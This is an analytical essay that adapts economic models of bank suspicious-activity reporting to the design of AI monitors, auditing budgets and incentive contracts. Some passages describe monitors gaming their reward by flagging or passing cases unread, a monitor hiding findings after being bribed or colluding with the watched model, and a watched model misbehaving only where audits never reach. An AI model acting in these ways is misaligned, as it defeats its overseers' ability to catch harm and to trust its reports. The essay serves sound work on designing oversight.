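With honest reporting, the probability of laundering is 15.5% for a reported transaction and 0.23% for an unreported one. The government then uncovers 39% of the laundering among reported transactions and 0.57% of the laundering among unreported ones, for a total of 699 cases a day. The average effort per transaction is still 5%, but it costs more because the government concentrates it on fewer transactions.

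Dividing the limits on the expected fine by the chance of discovery gives the limits on the fine itself:

| Fine | What the bank does | Laundering uncovered per day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 680*c* | Reads nothing, reports nothing | 100 |
| About 6,050*c* to 78,100*c* | Reads everything, reports what looks suspicious | 699 |
| Above about 78,100*c* | Reads everything, reports everything | 100 |

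If the fine is between 680*c* and 6,050*c*, the bank and the government cannot settle on fixed strategies. When the bank reports nothing, the government investigates unreported transactions at the 5% level, and the fine is high enough to make the bank start reading. Once the bank reports honestly, the government cuts that level to 0.57%, and the same fine is too low to keep the bank reading.

Takáts calls this rise and fall an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in tax economics that very high tax rates reduce revenue. The lowest and highest fines lead to the same number of prosecutions because the reports don't help the government choose where to look in either case. The highest fines are worse overall because the bank also spends money reading and reporting every transaction. A government unsure of the right fine should therefore lean towards a low one.

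More surprisingly, the fine should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm doubles, the government doubles its investigative effort, which also doubles the chance of discovering unreported laundering. The useful range of fines drops to between about 3,000*c* and 39,000*c*. A fine of 50,000*c*, which used to produce honest reports, now makes the bank report everything. Takáts suggests that the United States may have made this mistake after the September 2001 attacks, when it both raised fines and investigated harder.

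### When no fine works

The lower limit can be higher than the upper one, in which case no fine produces honest reporting. To avoid this, *m* + 0.116*c* must be no more than 0.018 × 442*c*, or 7.956*c*. Reading a transaction can therefore cost at most 7.84 times as much as reporting it. For any signal that is equally accurate on both kinds of transaction, the condition is:

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − *b*) × (2*h* − 1) / (1 − *h*)

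When a report costs far less than reading, any fine large enough to make the bank read is also large enough to make it report everything. If *m* is 10*c*, for example, the expected fine would have to be at least 562*c* to make the bank read and at most 442*c* to keep it from reporting everything.

A fee on each report can solve this problem. With *m* at 10*c*, a fee of about 0.28*c* is just enough to make the two limits meet, and a fee of *c* opens a range between them, from about 568*c* to 884*c*. Takáts describes the fee as a price for dilution, since each unnecessary report makes the others less informative and the bank otherwise has no reason to care. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole without losing the effect, as long as each bank still pays more when it files more. In an extended version of the model, with graded signals and graded reading effort,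 honest reporting generally requires such a fee.

When harm is rare, most reports are false alarms even from an honest bank, so a fee on every report has nearly the same effect as a penalty for false alarms, although it may seem unfair to charge the bank for correct reports too. In the running example, an honest bank would pay the fee on 11.6% of transactions and a false alarm penalty on 9.8%. A bank that reported everything would pay the fee on 100% and the penalty on 98%. The fee is more practical because the government can collect it without finding out which reports were wrong.

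### An extension: flags on unread cases

In the model, a bank must read a transaction before reporting it, because the reporting form requires details. An AI monitor, however, can return a flag even if nothing in the case influenced that flag. The following extension, which is not part of Takáts's paper, adds this option.

Let *m* be the cost to the monitor of reading a case, *c* the cost of a flag, and the expected penalty for a miss take the place of the expected fine. A monitor that flags every case unread pays *c* each time and never pays for a miss. An honest monitor pays *m* + 0.116*c*, plus the expected penalty on the 0.2% of cases that are harmful but look ordinary. Honesty is at least as cheap when:

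0.002 × expected penalty ≤ 0.884*c* − *m*

With a reading cost *m* of 0.5*c*, the upper limit falls from 442*c* to 192*c* while the lower limit stays at 34*c*, so reports become worthless at a much lower penalty. The condition for reports to be worth reading at any penalty also becomes ten times stricter: *m* can be at most 0.784*c*. The 0.784 is the monitor's hit rate minus the share of all cases it flags, or 0.9 − 0.116. These two rates are equal for a monitor that guesses at random, so its reports aren't worth reading at any cost above zero.

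This matters because an AI monitor uses far more computation to read a long transcript than to flag it by writing the word "true". If the monitor's reward includes a deduction for computation, *m* could be hundreds of times *c*, and then no penalty for misses will make it report honestly. The developer has to penalize flags too, and in the running example the total cost of a flag must be at least 1.28 times the cost of reading a case. Takáts gave a similar warning about bank reports, predicting that technology would make them cheaper and so encourage banks to cry wolf.

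If the reward doesn't penalise computation, *m* doesn't directly reduce the monitor's reward, though training may still favour flagging without reading because that policy is easier to learn.

### Reports and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts compared the model with US data from 1996 to 2004. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, began fining institutions for failing to report. Its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable.

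FinCEN also complained in 2005 that institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". In one case, a bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

These figures fit the model, but they are national trends over less than a decade, with no comparison group of banks that escaped the higher fines. Prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for failing to report, although other fines for money laundering had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities for unrelated reasons.

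Reporting has kept growing since then. Banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 reports in 2000 and 733,000 in 2008, according to Unger and van Waarden's *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (2009). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million filings from all types of business, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, and lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties for the year.

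Investigators do use these reports. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the criminal cases opened by the US tax authority in fiscal 2025 had at least one filing about the main subject, counting both suspicious activity reports and routine reports of large cash transactions. But only 11.7% of the authority's investigations began with a filing, so much of the value seems to come from looking up people already under investigation. An archive can be useful for this even if banks report everything and a new report is a poor sign that someone has committed a crime, because real reports contain names, dates and descriptions that the model leaves out.

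### Inspections of Italian banks

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used more detailed data and a comparison group in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. They compared changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks, weighting the uninspected banks to resemble the inspected ones in size, location, past reporting and several other respects.

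After an inspection, banks filed about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one's risk from 0 to 5. Reports rated 3 or higher rose by 1.7 a quarter and those rated lower by 1.6, so the new reports were not mainly worthless. The share rated 3 or higher showed no statistically significant change. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

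This is good evidence that more pressure on banks doesn't always dilute their reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts more useful reports when pressure pushes a negligent bank above the lower limit. Gara and colleagues didn't measure the effect of larger fines, so their results can't show where the upper limit lies. Supervisors also didn't choose banks at random, and the weighting corrects only for differences the researchers could observe.

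After an inspection, the number of reports that the banks themselves rated as high risk rose by 2.2 a quarter, compared with 0.5 for low risk, and the high-risk share rose by about 7 percentage points. The intelligence unit's ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed the new reports were more serious, or may have wanted to look more diligent.

### Dismissed reports in Italy

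dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italian banks. They studied the years from 2009 to 2012, after Italy replaced fixed reporting criteria with a system that relied more on the banks' own judgement. Reports rose relative to the volume of banking business. As a measure of false alarms, they used the number of reports that the intelligence unit dismissed, divided by the number it analysed. This rate rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 13.1% in 2010, 4.0% in 2011 and 5.4% in 2012.

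They interpret the early increase as crying wolf and attribute the later fall to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. That is plausible, but banks may also have needed a year or two to learn the new rules. The dismissal rate depends on the unit's workload and methods as well as the quality of the reports.

The rest of their evidence is weaker. They estimated how readily banks reported by comparing the number of reports with recorded crime in each province, so the finding that banks had lowered their standards partly restates the rise in reports. Their argument also requires laundering to fall as banks demand more evidence, but the coefficients in their regression table are positive. They had no data on misses and inferred from their model that misses had decreased.

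In their model, unlike in Takáts's, launderers respond to the risk of being caught. Banks that report more readily may therefore deter some laundering, which could justify extra false alarms. But if banks report everyone, a launderer is no more likely to be reported than an honest customer, and the reports no longer deter anyone.

### Low fines in the Netherlands

The Netherlands also gave banks more discretion over what to report, but there the number of reports fell. Unger and van Waarden found that reports from businesses other than money transfer firms halved, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

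The Dutch case shows that vague reporting duties don't always lead to defensive reporting. But it supports Takáts's explanation of why banks report defensively, because Dutch fines were small and rare. The maximum was €150,000, and prosecutors settled three-quarters of the cases they received, for amounts between €175 and €11,250. The American fines that Unger and van Waarden list ranged from $24 million to $80 million.

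Other differences could also explain the result. In 2005 the Netherlands raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000. The Dutch unit also checked reports against police and tax records, which contributed to its high success rate. Unger and van Waarden attribute much of the contrast to a less punitive legal culture, which a government cannot easily copy by changing one fine.

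The Dutch pattern has since reversed. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024*, the unit received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from just over 2 million in 2023, but declared fewer transactions suspicious (118,408, down from 180,578). The Dutch central bank, DNB, describes a sharp rise in reports from banks as they work harder to comply with the law. In March 2026 the national audit office said it was unclear whether the system was effective, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026).

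The totals don't separate the effect of stricter enforcement from other causes. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026) explains that businesses must report some transactions simply because they exceed a fixed amount. The unit then declares a transaction suspicious if it finds enough investigative interest or a clear link to crime, so the number declared suspicious also depends on what its analysts look for.

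### Which assumptions carry over to AI monitors

An AI monitor is usually as uncertain about a case as a bank is about a transaction. Its unnecessary flags also waste other people's time, which doesn't affect its reward unless the developer includes a penalty for them. As with banks, raising the chance that a miss is discovered without lowering the penalty is dangerous. If reviewers audit more unflagged cases and the developer trains the monitor on each miss they find, the effective penalty for a miss rises even if the penalty set in the reward stays the same.

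Banking law doesn't penalize false alarms, but AI developers can do so when they train a monitor. The imbalance could still return after deployment through the people who adjust its threshold. A missed attack may become a public incident, while most false alarms cause only small delays that nobody records. An operator who hears only about misses has the same reason as a fined bank to keep lowering the threshold.

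A monitor can also give a probability or a severity grade with each flag, so that reviewers can rank cases even if it flags all of them. But the Italian banks' risk ratings suggest that reporters under pressure may also exaggerate how serious their reports are, so monitors should be rewarded separately for grading severity accurately. Where a flag automatically blocks a command, the command is blocked whatever probability or grade the monitor gives.

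The largest difference is that an operator can check an AI monitor's evidence later. In Takáts's model, nobody can reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided, so the government fines it even for laundering that looked ordinary. Fear of these fines drives the bank to report everything. An operator can store the exact record that the monitor read and ask a person or a stronger system whether it contained signs of harm.

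In another extension of the model, the operator penalises only misses where the signs were visible. An honest monitor is then never penalised, and the upper limit disappears, so even a very heavy penalty doesn't make it flag ordinary-looking cases. The lower limit is still 34*c*. The monitor can also still flag everything without reading it, and does better that way than by being honest if *m* is more than 0.884*c*, so the developer may still need to penalise flags.

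This only works if reviewers can judge the evidence without hindsight. Once they know a case turned out harmful, they may mistake innocent details for warnings, and the monitor will again be penalized for misses it could not have avoided. Operators can reduce this risk by mixing the missed cases with harmless ones and hiding the outcomes until the reviewers have decided.

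## Spending a limited auditing budget

An operator can store everything a monitor read, but people need time to check it. Suppose the operator in the running example can do 500 audits a day, and every audit is correct. The monitor raises 11,600 flags a day, so auditors can check about one in 23.

### What one more flag costs

If the auditors read 500 randomly chosen flags a day, 15.5% of those cases are harmful, so they find about 78 harmful cases. If the monitor flags everything, they find 10 with the same number of audits.

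An extra flag doesn't add an audit. It competes with the other flags for the audits that already exist. If the queue holds *N* flags, a share *P* of them are correct, and the monitor adds one that is correct with probability *p*, then:

change in harmful cases found = 500 × (*p* − *P*) / (*N* + 1)

An extra flag helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average flag in the queue. In the running example, its probability of being correct must exceed 15.5%, well above the 4.8% threshold for a cost ratio of 20. Adding 1,000 ordinary-looking cases to the queue would reduce the daily finds from 78 to about 72. Removing the weakest flags raises the average, so the next weakest become harmful to keep too, and this continues until only the 500 most suspicious cases are left.

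This applies only when a flag has no use without an audit, unlike one that blocks a command by itself.

### Ranking, quotas and charges

The monitor in the running example can't pick out the 500 most suspicious cases, because it rates all the cases it flags as equally suspicious. Suppose it could also detect a strong sign of misbehaviour in a third of the harmful cases it flags and in 2% of the harmless ones. It would then raise 796 strong flags, 75% of them correct, and 10,804 weak flags, 11% of them correct. Auditors who checked the strong flags first would find 377 harmful cases a day, almost five times as many as if they chose flags at random.

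Ranking works even if the monitor overstates every probability, as long as the scores are in the right order. The order should also reflect the size of the harm. A 5% chance that an agent deleted a customer database probably deserves an audit before a 50% chance that it edited a file it should have left alone.

A quota limits how many cases the monitor may flag. With a quota of 500, a monitor that recognises strong signs would use its flags on those cases, and the auditors would again find 377. A monitor that can't tell strong signs from weak ones would have to choose among suspicious cases at random, and the auditors would find 78. A quota prevents the monitor from flagging everything, but it doesn't supply information that the monitor lacks. It is also awkward for a monitor that reads cases one at a time, because it has to decide on each case before seeing later ones that may be stronger.

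The operator can instead put a penalty on each flag, like the fee Takáts proposed for bank reports. If a hit earns one point, a miss earns nothing and each flag subtracts 0.2 points, the monitor should flag only cases with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, which here are the 796 strong ones. The number of flags can then rise when there is more harm. If harmful cases rose fivefold for a day, strong signs would appear in about 3,180 cases, and the operator would see the surge that a fixed quota would hide.

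The drawback of a charge is that a small change in it can greatly change the workload. At 0.1 points, the weak flags become worthwhile too, and the auditors get 11,600 flags instead of 796. An operator who doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance would do better to have the monitor score everything, then audit the highest-scoring items until the available audits are used up.

### A second monitor before the audit

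Another option is to have a second monitor read the flagged cases and pass on only those it also flags. It reads only 11.6% of the traffic, so it can be slower and more expensive than the first.

Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. It keeps 90% of the 1,800 hits and 10% of the 9,800 false alarms. That leaves 2,600 flags, of which 1,620 (62%) are correct, so 500 random audits now find 312 harmful cases. The second monitor also discards 180 hits, which lowers the combined hit rate to 81%. With 500 audits this loss doesn't matter, because the auditors couldn't have reached all the hits anyway.

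Independence is a lot to ask of two language models. They may share training data, or even be the same model with two prompts, and a harmless session that looks like an attack to one may well look like an attack to the other. If ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on harmless cases, the second monitor repeats this share of the first one's false alarms:

share repeated = *f* + ρ × (1 − *f*)

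The same formula with *h* in place of *f* gives the share of hits it keeps. With equal correlation on harmful and harmless cases, the results are:

| Correlation | Hits left | False alarms left | Precision | Found by 500 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,620 | 980 | 62% | 312 |
| 0.2 | 1,656 | 2,744 | 38% | 188 |
| 0.5 | 1,710 | 5,390 | 24% | 120 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 9,800 | 15.5% | 78 |

A correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the gain. An operator can check for correlation by running both monitors on the same random sample of harmless cases. If each monitor flags 10% of the sample, the overlap would be 1% of the sample for independent monitors and 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2.

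Similar monitors can still be worth combining. In Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code, the figures given earlier imply that the slower stage overturned about 95% of the fast stage's wrong blocks and only about 11% of its correct ones. The slower stage's extra reasoning can correct mistakes caused by haste, but is less likely to correct those caused by a misunderstanding both stages share.

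A second monitor also needs its own cost ratio. In its queue, 15.5% of cases are harmful, so its flags are informative only at ratios from about 0.6 to 49, compared with 5.4 to 441 for the first monitor. If a developer set both monitors to a ratio of 100, the second would pass every case on.

### Why some audits must go to unflagged cases

All these methods send auditors to the cases that look worst. Of the 88,400 cases the monitor doesn't flag, only 200 are harmful, so an auditor would have to read about 440 of them to find one. Reading the same number of randomly chosen flagged cases would find about 69. But an operator who never audits unflagged cases can discover misses only if the harm becomes obvious in some other way.

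The operator also can't estimate the hit rate by auditing only flags. Those audits would show that about 1,800 flagged cases a day are harmful, whether the monitor misses another 200 harmful cases (a 90% hit rate) or another 2,000 (a 47% hit rate).

If 100 of the 500 daily audits move to random unflagged cases, auditors find about 15 fewer harmful cases a day. Even if the random audits find no misses on the first day, the monitor could still be missing up to about 2,600 harmful cases a day, at 95% confidence. Over 30 days, though, the auditors would read 3,000 unflagged cases and expect to find about seven misses. That would put the hit rate between roughly 87% and 94%, within one standard error either way, which is enough to rule out a monitor that misses half of the harm.

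If there is a second monitor, auditing the cases it discards is more productive than auditing those the first monitor passed. In the independent example, the second monitor discards 9,000 flags, of which 180 (2%) are harmful. That is the same rate as in traffic overall and about nine times the rate among cases the first monitor passed.

Audits of unflagged cases also give the penalty for a miss its force. Suppose a developer trains the monitor on audit results, so that only the errors auditors find are penalised. With 400 audits of flags and 100 of unflagged cases, auditors check 3.4% of flags and 0.11% of the rest. A false alarm is then about 30 times as likely to come to light as a miss. A nominal cost ratio of 20 becomes an effective ratio of 0.66, and since that is below 5.4, the monitor does best by flagging nothing. To restore the intended ratio, the developer needs:

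required ratio = intended ratio × (audit rate for flags / audit rate for unflagged cases)

For an intended ratio of 20 and 500 audits in total, this gives:

| Daily audits of unflagged cases | Average time to find one miss | Required cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 days | 152 |
| 100 | 4 days | 610 |
| 50 | 9 days | 1,372 |
| 10 | 44 days | 7,468 |
| 0 | Never | None is high enough |

A rare heavy penalty also makes training much less stable than a frequent light one with the same average effect. In the fourth row, the monitor's behaviour would depend on one enormous penalty every six weeks. The audit rates change as the monitor learns. If it began to flag only the 796 strong cases, 400 audits would cover half of them. A false alarm would then be about 500 times as likely to be found as a miss, and the developer would have to recalculate the ratio.

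Random checks can work as an incentive even when they are infrequent. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that rewarding reporters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on a random sample, and paying them a constant amount for the rest, can require fewer checks than schemes that also compare reporters with one another. Random selection also matters because a monitored model that learned which cases escape audits could misbehave only in those cases.

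### Correcting a skewed sample

Auditors who review only the cases the monitor flags build up a biased sample. Suppose all 200 daily misses involve an agent leaking data through ordinary-looking web requests. None of these misses enters the audit record. Retraining the monitor on that record trains it to separate its past hits from its past false alarms, but not to detect the leaks, so each new version can pass them with as much confidence as the last.

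The remedy is to choose cases at random with known probabilities and weight each result by the number of cases it represents. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. The probabilities don't have to be equal, so the operator can still concentrate on suspicious cases. One possible split of the 500 audits is:

| Group | Cases | Audits | Harmful cases found | Cases each audit represents | Estimated harmful cases |
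|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flags | 796 | 300 | 226 | 2.65 | 600 |
| Weak flags | 10,804 | 100 | 11.1 | 108 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 88,400 | 100 | 0.23 | 884 | 200 |

Without weights, 47% of cases would appear to be harmful, and the monitor would appear to catch 99.9% of them. Weighting gives the true values, 2% and 90%. The developer can use the same weights in training, where they also restore the intended cost ratio because each discovered miss counts for the many that nobody audited.

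Weighting makes the estimates noisy. Most days the audits find no misses, and on a day when they find one, it counts as 884 misses, so the operator has to average over weeks. The method also fails for any group with no chance of an audit, because there is no result to weight. A rule that always audits the 500 highest scores has this flaw, however good the scores are. Large weights also magnify auditors' mistakes, so one harmless case wrongly marked as a miss would count as 884 misses.

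### AI-found software flaws in 2026

The search for software flaws shows what happens when AI models flag problems faster than experts can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected companies and open-source developers use its models to look for security flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the projects' maintainers. These models judge code rather than another model's behaviour, but each finding is still a flag that an expert has to check.

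According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after this review, partly because the firms and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report everything they had confirmed. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without the independent check. It describes human review as "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on October 8, reported just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By November 2, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

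Maintainers had a backlog too. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total number of findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

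The count of 217 probably understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Patches take time, so more may still come from recent reports. But even 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 findings maintainers had received.

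Duplicates made the backlog worse. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 in the ledger, nearly all of them added since September. A duplicate flag can be correct and still waste an audit. Comparing new flags with earlier ones before anyone checks them takes little effort and can avoid this.

Anthropic's figures also illustrate selection bias. Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, which is the precision among findings the firms reviewed. They reviewed 17% of all candidates, and Anthropic doesn't describe those as a random sample. Overall precision would be 16% if the remaining candidates were all false and 99% if they were all real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate covers only reviewed findings and counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix as correct.

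Maintainers can reach a very different verdict. VulnCheck tallied 34 reports that Anthropic sent to the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. That means it confirmed 24% of the 25 reports it had assessed. These results come from one project, and some of the rejected reports may describe genuine bugs that pose no security risk, so the figure doesn't refute the 94.2%. But it shows how much precision depends on who checks the flags and what they count as correct.

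Severity ratings were less useful for ranking findings than they could have been. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. An auditor who reviewed only the findings Claude rated critical or high would still have to review about nine in ten of them.

### Bug bounties after the flood

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws and usually charges nothing for invalid ones. Submitting a report is worthwhile when the chance of a payment, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of producing the report. Google's programme for its open-source software paid between $100 and $31,337. Someone who could generate reports for $1 each would profit on average if each had more than a 1% chance of earning the minimum. AI has lowered the cost of writing a report much faster than the cost of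 checking one.

On October 1, 2026, Google suspended that programme until 2027. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The suspension did not cover reports about supply-chain security, and Google pointed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that rewards patches.

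The curl project had already ended its bounty for security reports. It announced the change in January 2026 and moved the reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), curl's maintainer, wrote in *curl security moves again* that the move had been a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne in March but did not bring back the payments.

Curl still received a large number of reports after it ended the bounty, but their quality improved. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Ending the payments may have discouraged people who submitted careless reports in the hope of money. But AI models also became much better at finding flaws over the same period, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much each change contributed.

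Reports improved, but Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each one takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. Later that month curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, ten reports would fill the working day of five people. A charge or quota can reduce a queue of mostly accurate reports on minor problems because it applies to correct reports too, while a penalty for false alarms does little.

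The project did adopt a quota for proposed code changes, allowing each contributor only two open at a time, whether or not they use AI. For security reports, it chose to sort by severity and find more people to check them. Since October 26, it has handled only high and critical reports in private and asked researchers to post the rest publicly, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He expects more people to share the work but doesn't expect each report to take less of it. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem.

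Rewarding patches, as Google suggests, would give maintainers something more useful than another report, but it may not save them much time. In Stenberg's experience, most of the work is deciding whether a reported flaw is real, and the fix is usually quick after that.

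## Keeping the monitor attentive and honest

Rankings, quotas and audits assume that the monitor has read the cases before judging them. Reading takes effort or computation, and a monitor may gain little from it when misbehaviour is rare. It may also read carefully but keep quiet about what it finds, because the party it watches has threatened or bribed it, or because its own aims differ from the operator's.

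### Why a monitor stops reading

Suppose the monitor in the running example loses 1 unit for reading a case, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss. If it reads everything, it loses an average of 1.69 units per case: 1 for reading, 0.49 for false alarms and 0.2 for misses. If it passes every case unread, it loses an average of 2, so reading is worthwhile. Now suppose the watched model improves and only 1% of its cases are harmful. The monitor still loses about 1.6 units per case if it reads everything, but only 1 if it passes everything. It does best to stop reading once fewer than about 1.7% of cases are harmful, and the watched model can then misbehave without the monitor catching it.

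Researchers who study blockchains, which are ledgers shared by computers that don't trust one another, call this the Verifier's Dilemma. Some blockchains pay members to check other members' computations. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove that no payment scheme can make it stable for both worker and checker to be honest if the checker answers only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking takes effort. When everyone does honest work, a checker who says "success" without looking gives the same answers as a careful one, so no scheme can pay the careful one more. Heavier penalties reduce the rate of cheating but can't bring it to zero.

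When harm is rare, training includes few cases in which an AI monitor scores better by reading carefully than by approving everything, even if its reward doesn't penalize computation.

### Rahman's contract

One way to keep a monitor attentive and honest is for the person in charge to order some of the violations. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) works out a contract based on this idea. Rahman's 2010 draft introduces it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. A bonus for finding no mismatch has the same flaw, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count to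 know which answer earns his wage.

The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, who loses one unit whenever he watches Friday. Suppose the owner secretly orders Friday to work 98% of the time and to shirk 2% of the time. Robinson doesn't know the order. The owner pays him for a report that matches it, and the payment is one divided by the probability of that order:

| Secret order | Payment for reporting "worked" | Payment for reporting "shirked" |
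|---|---|---|
| Work (98%) | 1.02 | 0 |
| Shirk (2%) | 0 | 50 |

If Robinson always reports "worked" without looking, he earns 0.98 × 1.02, or 1 unit on average. Always reporting "shirked" earns 0.02 × 50, which is also 1. Watching and telling the truth earns 2, minus the 1 unit that watching costs. All three options are equally good, and any increase in both payments makes watching the best. If both payments rise by 10%, watching leaves him with 1.2 units, compared with 1.1 for either blind report.

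The owner can make ordered violations as rare as he likes, but the payment for catching one grows as they become rarer, reaching 1,000 units at one in a thousand. Each one also loses him the work Friday would have done. Rahman suggests avoiding that loss by ordering something harmless, such as a change of socks. A harmless marker like this would test whether an AI monitor had read a case, but not whether it could recognise harm.

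The contract pays Robinson nothing for reporting that Friday shirked against orders. Reporting it is still his best choice, because he can't tell disobedience from an ordered violation. Robinson must also have no other way to learn the order. If Friday tells him, both can collect their pay without any effort.

Rahman points to many similar arrangements in practice. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers, shops hire mystery shoppers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work.

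### Planting harmful and harmless cases

The operator of an AI monitor doesn't need to order the watched model to misbehave. It can plant prepared sessions among the real ones and score the monitor on those alone, since it knows their answers. Suppose two of every 100 cases are planted, a correct verdict on a planted case earns 200 units, and reading any case costs one. The monitor has its usual 90% accuracy on harmful and harmless cases. Per 100 cases, it earns:

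| Planted cases | Flag everything unread | Pass everything unread | Read and report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful | 400 | 0 | 260 |
| Two harmless | 0 | 400 | 260 |
| One of each | 200 | 200 | 260 |

With only harmful plants, the monitor does best to flag everything, and a larger reward makes this worse. With only harmless plants, it does best to pass everything. Only the mixture makes reading the best choice. With *t* for the share of cases that are planted harmful ones, and an equal share of planted harmless ones, reading pays when:

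reward × *t* × (*h* − *f*) > cost of reading a case

Here the reward must exceed 125 units. This threshold doesn't depend on the real base rate, so the monitor's incentive to read is the same even if the watched model never misbehaves.

The mixture of plants also sets the monitor's threshold, just as the mixture of training data does, so for a cost ratio of 20 the harmless plants again need 2.45 times the weight of the harmful ones. That extra weight makes it more rewarding to pass everything without reading, so the incentive to read has to be stronger. The available rewards, averaged over all cases, must be at least 5.3 times the cost of reading a case, compared with 2.5 times under equal weights.

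After deployment, when rewards no longer change the monitor, the operator can use planted cases to measure its hit rate. By planting 1,000 harmful cases a day, the operator could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points in one day, whereas random audits of unflagged cases took a month to give a rougher figure. But the estimate covers only the kinds of harm that the operator thought to plant.

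### Rare targets in human search

Psychologists have found that people searching for tumours in scans or weapons in luggage miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect.

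*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

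A shift like this can happen without carelessness. The threshold rule requires stronger evidence for a flag when harm is rarer, so even a perfectly attentive searcher with fixed costs would miss a larger share of targets. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that attention also matters. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses at 10%. That conclusion depends on participants' reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers couldn't assign mind wandering at random.

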